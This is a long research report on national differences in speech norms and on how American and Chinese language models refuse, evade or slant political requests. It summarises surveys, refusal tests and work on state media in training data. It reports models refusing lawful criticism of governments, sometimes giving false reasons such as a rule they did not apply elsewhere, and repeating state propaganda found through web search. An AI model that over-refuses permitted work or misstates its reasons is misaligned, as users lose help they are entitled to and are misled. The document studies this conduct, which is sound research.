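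The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, had YouGov and its partners survey opinion on free speech in 33 countries in October 2024. Average support across several issues ranged from 54% in Jordan to 88% in Norway. If those were answers to a single question, about 14% of the variation would lie between the two countries and 86% within them. Adding the other 31 countries could not raise the share between countries above about 15%, because their averages all fall between these two. The share would be larger for a question that divided countries more sharply, such as 38% if support were 90% in one country and 30% in another.

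Differences within a country can be as large as differences between countries. Reason's *Survey* reports that 76% of Trump voters in the same survey would allow speech that offends minorities, compared with 54% of Harris voters. Opinion can also change quickly. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that the share of young Americans who would let people insult the flag fell from 71% in 2021 to 43% in 2024. A model tuned to young Americans' views in 2021 would have been out of date on this question by 2024.

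However, individual disagreement is easy to overstate. In Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, each person's position on an axis rests on about seven choices, assuming the requests were divided evenly among the axes, and on fewer in the main analysis, which left out choices of the default Llama answer. With so few choices, someone who picked at random would often land far from the middle. Some of the spread within each country is therefore noise, which makes differences between countries look like a smaller share of the total variation than they are.

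The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, seems to point the other way. Millions of volunteers from 233 countries and territories decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The national averages formed three large clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Eastern cluster, for example, had a weaker preference for saving the young over the old. But these averages don't show how much people within each country disagreed. Participants in both the Moral Machine and PRISM didn't have to live with their choices, but PRISM's participants rated answers to their own questions, which is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot.

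### What people would let AI produce

The Future of Free Speech also asked people what generative AI should be able to create. Its director describes the results in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech group. In every country surveyed, including those most supportive of free speech, fewer than half of respondents would let AI produce content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Deepfakes of politicians (realistic but fabricated images or recordings) had the least support, with no more than 38% approval in any country. In the United States, 21.5% approved of sensitive AI content such as these deepfakes, according to Reason.

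People seem to hold AI-generated speech to a stricter standard than human speech. The director, Jacob Mchangama, told Latham that most Americans would let a person insult the flag, but far fewer would let someone do it with AI-generated content. So free-speech laws and polls about human speech are poor guides to what the same public wants from a chatbot.

The order of the countries changes too. The Wire, an Indian news site, lists the countries at each end of the ranking on deepfakes. This table shows their ranks in the think tank's index of support for free speech in general, where 1 is the most supportive.

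| Among the most tolerant of political deepfakes | Free-speech rank | Among the least tolerant | Free-speech rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 3 | Venezuela | 5 |
| South Korea | 12 | Chile | 6 |
| Taiwan | 17 | United Kingdom | 7 |
| India | 24 | France | 14 |
| Indonesia | 30 | Germany | 15 |

The countries that tolerate deepfakes least rank higher for free speech on average, possibly because people in countries like Chile or Britain regard a deepfake as a fraud rather than an opinion. If so, the question measures attitudes to deception more than to political criticism.

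The flyer against a head of state needs no fabricated video, and plain criticism of a government isn't among the AI content that Latham lists from the survey, which consists of deepfakes, insults to the flag, and offence to minorities or religion. The nearest evidence concerns human speech. A median of 90% across the 33 countries would allow criticism of the government, according to Madhyamam's *India ranks 24th in global free speech support index*. Support was below 75% in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and the four African countries. Even there, a chatbot that refused all criticism of the government could be stricter than much of the public, but this is uncertain because people hold machines to a stricter standard.

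On religion, what people tell pollsters may differ from what they think. The survey's 2021 round included a list experiment, which its organisers describe in The Business Standard's *People want free speech—for themselves*. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and another sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. People say only how many statements they accept, so nobody has to reveal a view on the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who accept it. Estimated tolerance of offence to religion was 36 percentage points higher than in direct answers in Russia, 22 points higher in Turkey and 15 in Indonesia. A developer who relied on the direct answers might train a chatbot to follow a taboo that many people observe only in public.

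The published AI findings don't cover sexual content. An older survey, Pew Research Center's *The boundaries of free speech and a free press* (2015), asked whether people should be free to say sexually explicit things in public. Among Americans who gave free speech a high priority, 60% agreed, compared with 31% of other Americans. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between Norway and Jordan on free speech in general, but it doesn't show whether people would accept the same material from a chatbot.

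### Tone, private life and politics

"Culture" can mean how bluntly a chatbot writes, what advice it gives about marriage, or whether it will mock a prophet. The evidence for national differences is stronger for some of these than for others.

People clearly differ in the tone they want from a chatbot, but it is unclear whether those preferences vary by country. About 15% of PRISM participants mentioned how human an AI should seem. Of these, 57% wanted it to seem more human, and some asked for warmth or even a pretence of empathy. Another 33% objected to AI seeming human, including one who called it "very creepy". Men were about 6 percentage points less likely than women to ask for politeness, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points less likely than those with less education.

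Some regional differences were larger. People from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely than a comparison group to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty, and people from the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to want a model they could customise. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran these comparisons to generate hypotheses rather than test them, and could not explain most of what they found. Their two human coders also agreed only moderately about which values a reply contained. A developer would therefore have little basis for giving Germans a more cautious chatbot by default.

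There is better evidence on what people want from advice about private life, and most of it suggests that preferences vary within countries. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. Their survey found substantial demand for each kind of answer in both France and India. It covered only five countries, none of them in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia, so it can't rule out larger differences between countries elsewhere.

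People also disagree about relationships with AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that nearly one in five people considered a romantic relationship with an AI acceptable. This worldwide figure does not show whether views differ by country.

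The evidence that countries differ is strongest for political and religious limits on human speech, though people may be more tolerant about religion in private than their public answers suggest. There is much less evidence that they differ on the same limits for AI. The 33-country survey, the broadest evidence available, found majorities against several kinds of offensive AI content in every country, though the size of the majority varied. The survey predates two years of rapid growth in chatbots' abilities and number of users.

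People in different countries can mean different things by the same word, and a survey would record their answers as agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe group discussions about AI in Nigeria, Germany and Japan, where participants all wanted AI in education to be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean good-quality answers, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean answers adapted to the student.

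### Using a model one disagrees with

People who dislike some of a model's norms would reject it only if they noticed those norms, cared about them more than about the model's usefulness, and had something better to switch to. Experiments that ask people to pick a favourite answer don't measure most of these conditions. A person who ranks an answer second out of four may still be content with it.

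Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with wide agreement. Reflecting the user's own values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely. Many people may therefore tolerate a foreign model's politics if its answers are correct, while a sizeable minority cares a good deal about whether a model reflects their values. These ratings are only a rough guide to what people later do, since Kirk and colleagues found that they correlated weakly with the reasons people gave for choosing particular answers.

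Refusals may annoy users more than a foreign point of view does. In PRISM, answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" scored lower than others, and outright refusals scored lower still. These effects were small. Together, all the style and refusal features that Kirk and colleagues measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores. But the effects suggest that making a model avoid a country's sensitive subjects, so as not to offend people there, can displease those same people.

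There is also some evidence that people approve of norms written in other countries. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company changed some rules where they didn't. This is the kind of approval that matters here, but the sample was small and OpenAI was asking about its own rules. People who agree with a set of rules in general may also still object strongly to a single answer about a king or a prophet.

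People can trust a chatbot without trusting the country it comes from. Participants in the Global Dialogues trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their AI chatbot, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. But in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a median of only 37% of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trusted China. American models still have users almost everywhere, and Chinese models have many users abroad.

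People also keep using other technologies that worry them. In an eight-country survey, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 90% of people who used social media for political news worried about online misinformation, versus 83% of those who didn't, a pattern the researchers call "platform ambivalence". Social media differ from chatbots because people stay partly because their friends are there, and the survey didn't ask about foreign ownership. Still, the survey shows that heavy use is weak evidence of approval. People may also use a foreign model because their employer chose it or because no local one is as good.

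The same people may want their government to set limits. In every country but Taiwan in the 33-country survey, the most popular option was for both governments and technology companies to regulate generative AI. But people don't necessarily trust officials to do it. In a May 2025 American poll by FIRE, 69% were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. A government that restricts a popular foreign chatbot may therefore find support among the chatbot's users, though some of them will also suspect the government's motives.

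## How restrictive countries' speech norms appear in American models

One country's limits on speech can reach users in another through American models. Two research teams published evidence in 2026 that these models often do not treat criticism of rulers as Californians do. One team found that several of them decline to write protest material against rulers who punish criticism at home, even when the request comes from a free country. The other found that American models describe a government more favourably in its own language if that government controls the press.

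### Ten models and a protest flyer

The Oversight Board, a panel of 20 experts, decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Some of its cases concern governments that press Meta to delete criticism. In March 2026, its researchers asked language models for nearly the same flyer against a head of state as the one described earlier. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published that July, covers ten models from six providers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

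Meta funds the Board, so readers may suspect the research of favoring Meta's model over its rivals'. The money goes through an irrevocable trust that Meta does not control, Meta took no part in the research, and the Board commissioned an independent review from the firm Duco Advisors. The research also found one of the clearest gaps between countries in Meta's own model.

The researchers chose five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), which have and enforce laws against criticising those in power. The five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely use them. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries' political freedom, rates the restrictive five "not free" and the permissive five "free". For each jurisdiction the researchers picked four targets: an office such as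 the king, a named person, a ruling party or other institution, and the government in general.

Each target got seven prompts. Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target has done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting that violence. Ten models and five repetitions of each prompt brought the total to 14,000 requests (10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5). Technical faults spoiled 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

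All the prompts were in English. The researchers sent them from an Australian internet address because Australia protects political speech and was not one of the countries tested. They queried the models directly rather than through chatbot apps, turned off the cloud providers' optional filters, and used a system prompt telling each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Users of ordinary apps might see more or different refusals. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or if its flyer praised the target or stayed neutral. Software sorted the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

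### Refusals by model and country

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% about restrictive ones. They therefore still wrote about two-thirds of the material that restrictive governments would object to. DeepSeek's two models do not account for the gap, because the averages for the eight American models alone come to about 16% and 34%. Individual models differed enormously:

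| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

The other two models were Claude Opus 4.1, which refused about 55% of requests even when they concerned permissive jurisdictions, and GPT-5 mini. Together, these two must have refused roughly two-thirds of requests about restrictive jurisdictions for the ten-model average to reach 34%.

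GPT-5.2 and Llama would be almost equally unhelpful to someone who wants to mock a restrictive government. But GPT-5.2 was about as unhelpful with criticism of any other government, while Llama refused only for countries where the law punishes critics.

The Oversight Board also fitted a statistical model to account for some AI models, jurisdictions and targets drawing more refusals than others. It estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 27. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten jurisdictions are too few to measure its size well. The raw percentages give a figure of only about 3.2 because they include AI models that never refuse.

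China had a refusal rate of 45%, according to *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Taiwan's average refusal rate was about 24%, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions, and was higher than that of one restrictive jurisdiction. The two Claude models had the largest increases for Taiwan, of 35 and 40 percentage points. The Board's table of Taiwan results contradicts its text on the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, apparently because some rows are labeled with the wrong model, so the table is unreliable for those models.

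The requests for flyers against named leaders show how differently three American models drew the line. The table gives refusals out of five attempts:

| Target of the flyer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (United States) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III (United Kingdom) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
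| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama also refused all five requests for a flyer against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. Five attempts are too few to distinguish three refusals from four, but a difference between zero and five is unlikely to be chance.

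Models often gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Erdogan and replied, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule about world leaders when it refused to criticise Xi. A user who asked only once would have no reason to doubt that the rule existed.

Many companies build their own products on these models, so one model's refusals can appear in a marketing tool or a charity's writing assistant whose makers never considered what it should refuse. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) reports that Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, called the effect "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". The user won't get the flyer from that product even if her own government permits it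 and her neighbours approve of it.

### Opinions about governments

The pattern differed on the three yes-or-no questions, where models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. Grok, Llama and the two DeepSeek models almost always gave one, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly declined. Gemini 3 Flash had written every flyer and limerick, so a model can criticise a ruler on request but still decline to give its own political opinion when a user asks for it.

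When models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments. The Oversight Board found no significant difference between the groups in answers about whether a leader had done a good job.

The models' reasoning helps reconcile the first two results. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in a restrictive jurisdiction, 57% mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against protesting in a permissive one. Much of the advice concerned what might happen to the protester rather than the merits of the government. Llama, for example, never recommended supporting an authority in a restrictive jurisdiction, but it sometimes advised against protesting there.

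These averages depend on the few models that did not refuse to answer. Llama and Grok produced most of the gap on support, and Llama and the DeepSeek models produced most of the gap on protest. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, which is unsurprising because its developer is subject to Chinese censorship law. Grok's answers were harsh on almost all authorities, favouring them in 2% of answers about China, 2% about Chile and 3% about the United States, but 49% about Taiwan.

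The models refused requests involving violence about equally often for permissive jurisdictions (94%) and restrictive ones (92%). Grok was again an exception, refusing 61% for permissive jurisdictions and 89% for restrictive ones.

### State media in the training text

A government can also influence a model it does not regulate, by filling the web with its own text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) traces this influence through six linked studies. Five concern China, where the researchers could identify newspaper articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted.

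The first study looked for state text in the kind of data developers use for pretraining. The researchers collected about 530,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189 million Chinese-language documents, for long passages with the same wording as those articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

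That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, a comparison the researchers have publicised, but it compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for wording copied from Wikipedia instead, the ratio was 12. More important for developers, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking every state newspaper would still let most of this text through.

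OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. The researchers gave five models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media and checked whether they could supply the next ten almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore very probably included state text, though this doesn't show that the text affected the models' politics.

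In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested cause and effect by further pretraining Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on general Chinese web text. The researchers compared each version's answers with the original model's to see which were more favourable to China's government. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer half the time. After only 6,400 articles, the version trained on scripted news did so almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese.

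The other two versions also moved in the government's favour, but less. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy, not an autocracy, while the one trained on general web text still called it autocratic. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and less to Korean. The researchers warn that the experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a real model. Models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and the state text came at the end of this training, whereas a commercial developer would mix it with the rest of the data.

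If state text has the same effect on commercial models, they should describe China's rulers more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages. The answers were translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75% of the time for questions about China and 53% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. With a language model as judge, the figure for questions about China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Within each company, the figure was higher for the larger model.

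The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. In the ChatGPT records, half of the political requests in Chinese asked for something like a school essay or a work document, so a user could hand in the government's phrasing as her own without having asked for an opinion.

### Thirty-seven other countries

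China might be a special case, so for the sixth study Waight and colleagues examined 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its media should supply much of the text in that language. Countries such as Thailand and Vietnam qualify, but Spanish-speaking countries do not. The researchers asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. They compared the answers with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

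Compared with answers in English, answers in the national language favoured the authorities more where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. This is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to have less text online, and citizens may praise their rulers out of fear, even without the influence of state newspapers. The researchers base their case on all six studies together, and they accept that each study's results alone could have other explanations.

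*State Media Control Influences LLMs*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the paper's test for Chinese propaganda would apply equally to American national myths in English-language sources. This is a fair objection, because if answers in Chinese are more favorable to Beijing than answers in English, the English answers could be either accurate or biased against Beijing. But it does not explain why the gap should be wider where press freedom is lower. Waight and colleagues also say that any institution that publishes a lot of consistent text could have a similar influence, and they found signs of this for public health agencies' vaccine schedules.

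### The same tests on newer models

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half. By the end, the companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers reran their analyses on current ones. The team's article in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, shows the same relationship with press freedom for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. Messing, a co-author, puts the correlation between press freedom and pro-government bias at −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

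All the current models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, and the gap tended to be larger in the newer ones. They also completed state-media phrases far more often than the older models had, though that alone doesn't prove greater political influence, since larger models memorise more of everything. Messing ranked nine models by how favourable they were to China, using the Bradley-Terry formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first in both languages, while the American models' bias depends much more on the language of the question than DeepSeek's does.

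Several of the researchers have ties to the industry, which Waight and colleagues list on the paper's website. Messing took a job at Google DeepMind after the journal had accepted the article. The team has published its code and prompts, so others can check the results.

Newer models have also replaced the ten that the Oversight Board tested, and the Board has not published a repeat of the test. Its percentages describe the models as of March 2026, and current versions of Claude or Gemini may behave better or worse.

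### Why an American model might refuse

The Oversight Board could not determine why models refused more often for restrictive countries. It lists bias in the training text, side effects of post-training and companies' worries about legal risk as possible causes, and thinks several may contribute. Some of its detailed results fit certain explanations better than others.

State media in the training text explains these refusals poorly, although Waight and colleagues' work makes it an obvious candidate. Propaganda would teach a model to praise a government, but Llama refused to write flyers against Xi and never recommended supporting him. The Board also wrote its prompts in English, and Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state text has less influence in English. Ordinary news could have contributed instead. English reports about Thailand's king often concern people on trial for insulting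 him, and a model could learn from them to treat such criticism as forbidden. If so, a free press helped spread the restrictions it reported on. Neither team tested this.

Caution about users' safety explains more of the results. Models refused to write flyers, which people carry at protests, more often than limericks. They also mentioned risk when they advised people not to join a protest. The flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not mention Australia, so a model could reasonably conclude that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok, where they could be imprisoned for it.

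This weakens the claim that speech limits cross borders. The Board's main example, which Calvert and the Associated Press both repeated, is people in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia, but no prompt described such people. Refusals to write limericks are better evidence that an Australian joking at home would meet Thai or Chinese limits, because the limerick prompt doesn't mention a protest, but those refusals were less common.

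Legal caution is hard to tell apart from concern for safety, because the law is what makes the flyer dangerous. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning almost always cited lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. All six companies tell their users to obey local law, and training based on such rules could lead a model to apply the laws of any country a user names. But Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Erdogan, even though the Board chose Turkey because it enforces such laws.

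Neither form of caution explains the results for Taiwan. A flyer against President Lai is legal and safe to hand out in Taipei, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write one four times out of five. The refusals seem to reflect a general tendency to avoid anything that touches on China's disputes. They cannot reflect deference to Beijing, because China's government would be glad to see Lai criticised.

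The evidence for a deliberate policy is thin. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive jurisdictions. A company that had decided to protect foreign rulers would presumably have done so in both models. GPT-5.2 treated the two groups of countries alike, in line with OpenAI's specification, though it refused more than the specification seems to require. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects, but in *An Export We Don't Want* he regards the result as harmful whatever the cause.

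The Board changed the target and the type of request but kept the user's circumstances the same, so its design can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by stating in the prompt that the protest is in Brisbane, or by inventing a country with a law against insulting its president. For open-weight models, they could also compare versions before and after post-training. Waight and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, but it shows only that state text can make a model's answers more favourable. They did not study refusals, and the Board did not test other languages, so neither study shows whether Claude is more likely to refuse a flyer against Xi when the user writes in Chinese.

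### Influence through web search

Chatbots increasingly search the web before they answer, which lets governments influence those answers faster than they could through training data. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested topics that mainstream news outlets had hardly covered. Searches on these topics turned up mainly sites that follow the Kremlin's line. Claude repeated contested or false claims from such sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%, often without warning. The rate would surely be lower for well-reported subjects, but a government could exploit this weakness within days by publishing on a subject that nobody else has written about.

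Deliberate attempts to shape training data are harder to establish. The Nature team has no evidence that governments have tried to influence models, but expects them to try in the future. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School in Barcelona, who worked on neither project, suggests that developers stop counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources. He also recommends testing models in many languages, according to the Associated Press report *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026).

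The companies know more than any outside researcher about what they trained their models to refuse, but they have offered no explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the Associated Press about the Nature paper. When Fortune asked about both pieces of research in August, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models and to tell users when a law or company policy is behind a refusal. For now, when a model refuses to make someone's flyer, that person has only the model's explanation, which may cite a rule that doesn't exist.

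## Chinese models and their reception abroad

The Chinese government has published its rules on what a model may write and a method for testing models against them, so the reasons for a Chinese model's refusals are largely public. The rules cover services for people in mainland China, but people in many other countries now use models that Chinese companies build under these rules.

### Rules and pass marks

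China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of ideals, which includes patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. A flyer against Xi Jinping could break several of these rules. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

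Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, they do this before release. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 48 in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert lists 72 more for March and April.

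The measures do not specify how often a model must refuse. Those figures come from a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It describes three tests of a model's answers:

| What the test covers | Questions the company must prepare | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
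|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these concern the core socialist values, and others include discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. Companies write the questions themselves and update them monthly. The questions must cover every language the service supports, so a chatbot that offers English needs questions in English. Companies also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. Before training, they must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

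The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. Because an answer that harms the national image fails the content test, the developer's safest option is probably to train the model to give the official position.

It is uncertain how strictly companies follow the standard. The 90% requirement is in its main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". In *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all of the guidelines. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) treats the guidelines as more than advisory, because companies need approval to launch. DeepSeek and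 Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, so they must know what it requires. Regulators also dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, though not only for political violations, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Refusals and errors on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics for their paper *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

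When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model tested refused more than 2.8%. Most of these models date from 2023, and the newest from early 2025, so the percentages do not describe current products. They also depend heavily on which questions are asked. *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (IANS, 2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 refused about 85% of a different set of sensitive prompts.

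Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers to about 22% of questions, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the American range, so the evidence that Chinese models make more errors is weaker than the evidence that they refuse more. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, and a user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to suspect censorship.

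Censorship could produce these results in two ways. Companies may restrict their models to comply with the law, or the models may have learned from a Chinese web after censors had removed the facts. Pan and Xu think the second explanation is insufficient. If training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like the American ones when questioned in English. They refused less in English, but the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

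Pan and Xu's other main test used 30 less sensitive topics, on which the two groups' refusal rates were much closer. This makes general technical weakness an unlikely cause of the refusals, but it is weaker evidence against censored training text as the cause. The researchers had checked that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information on these topics, so a model trained on censored text should also refuse less often on them. A third piece of evidence is that ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect, though its openness may equally be explained by its origin in an academic group. Pan and Xu accept that they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals, but their results and the published pass marks together make it the most likely main cause.

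### Criticism and calls to organise

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated complaints about rulers but removed posts that could lead people to gather, whichever side the posts supported. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chinese models make the same distinction in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*.

They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked only for help expressing an opinion, while others asked for help organising people. Half supported the government and half opposed it. The researchers set otherwise identical requests in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. They gave them to four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones. These are the rates of open refusal in English:

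| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Fictional place | Organising | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86% | 24% | 29% | 60% | 33% |
| American | 23% | 0% | 0.3% | 15% | 0.5% |

Kimi explained how to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but when the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and directed the user to official channels. The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to mobilise the government's supporters and 24% of requests to express support for it, which a rule against criticism alone would not produce.

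However, the models were less tolerant of criticism than the older censorship research would predict. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking anyone to act, even though they could recognise that such requests weren't organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests rather than fulfil them, the three models that completed the task labelled 95% of the critical ones correctly. A developer has little reason to copy the censors' tolerance, because it can get into trouble for an answer that goes too far but loses little by refusing a harmless request. Liu and colleagues suggest such caution as one explanation, alongside the training data and side effects of other safety training.

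When asked in Chinese, the same models often evaded a request without openly refusing it, either by referring the user to official channels or by qualifying their help so heavily that it was of little use. These evasions made up 23% of answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. The gap in open refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models evaded requests instead of refusing them. A test that counts only open refusals would make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. The Chinese-language results are preliminary because AI reviewers coded the answers and the researchers have not yet resolved the reviewers' disagreements.

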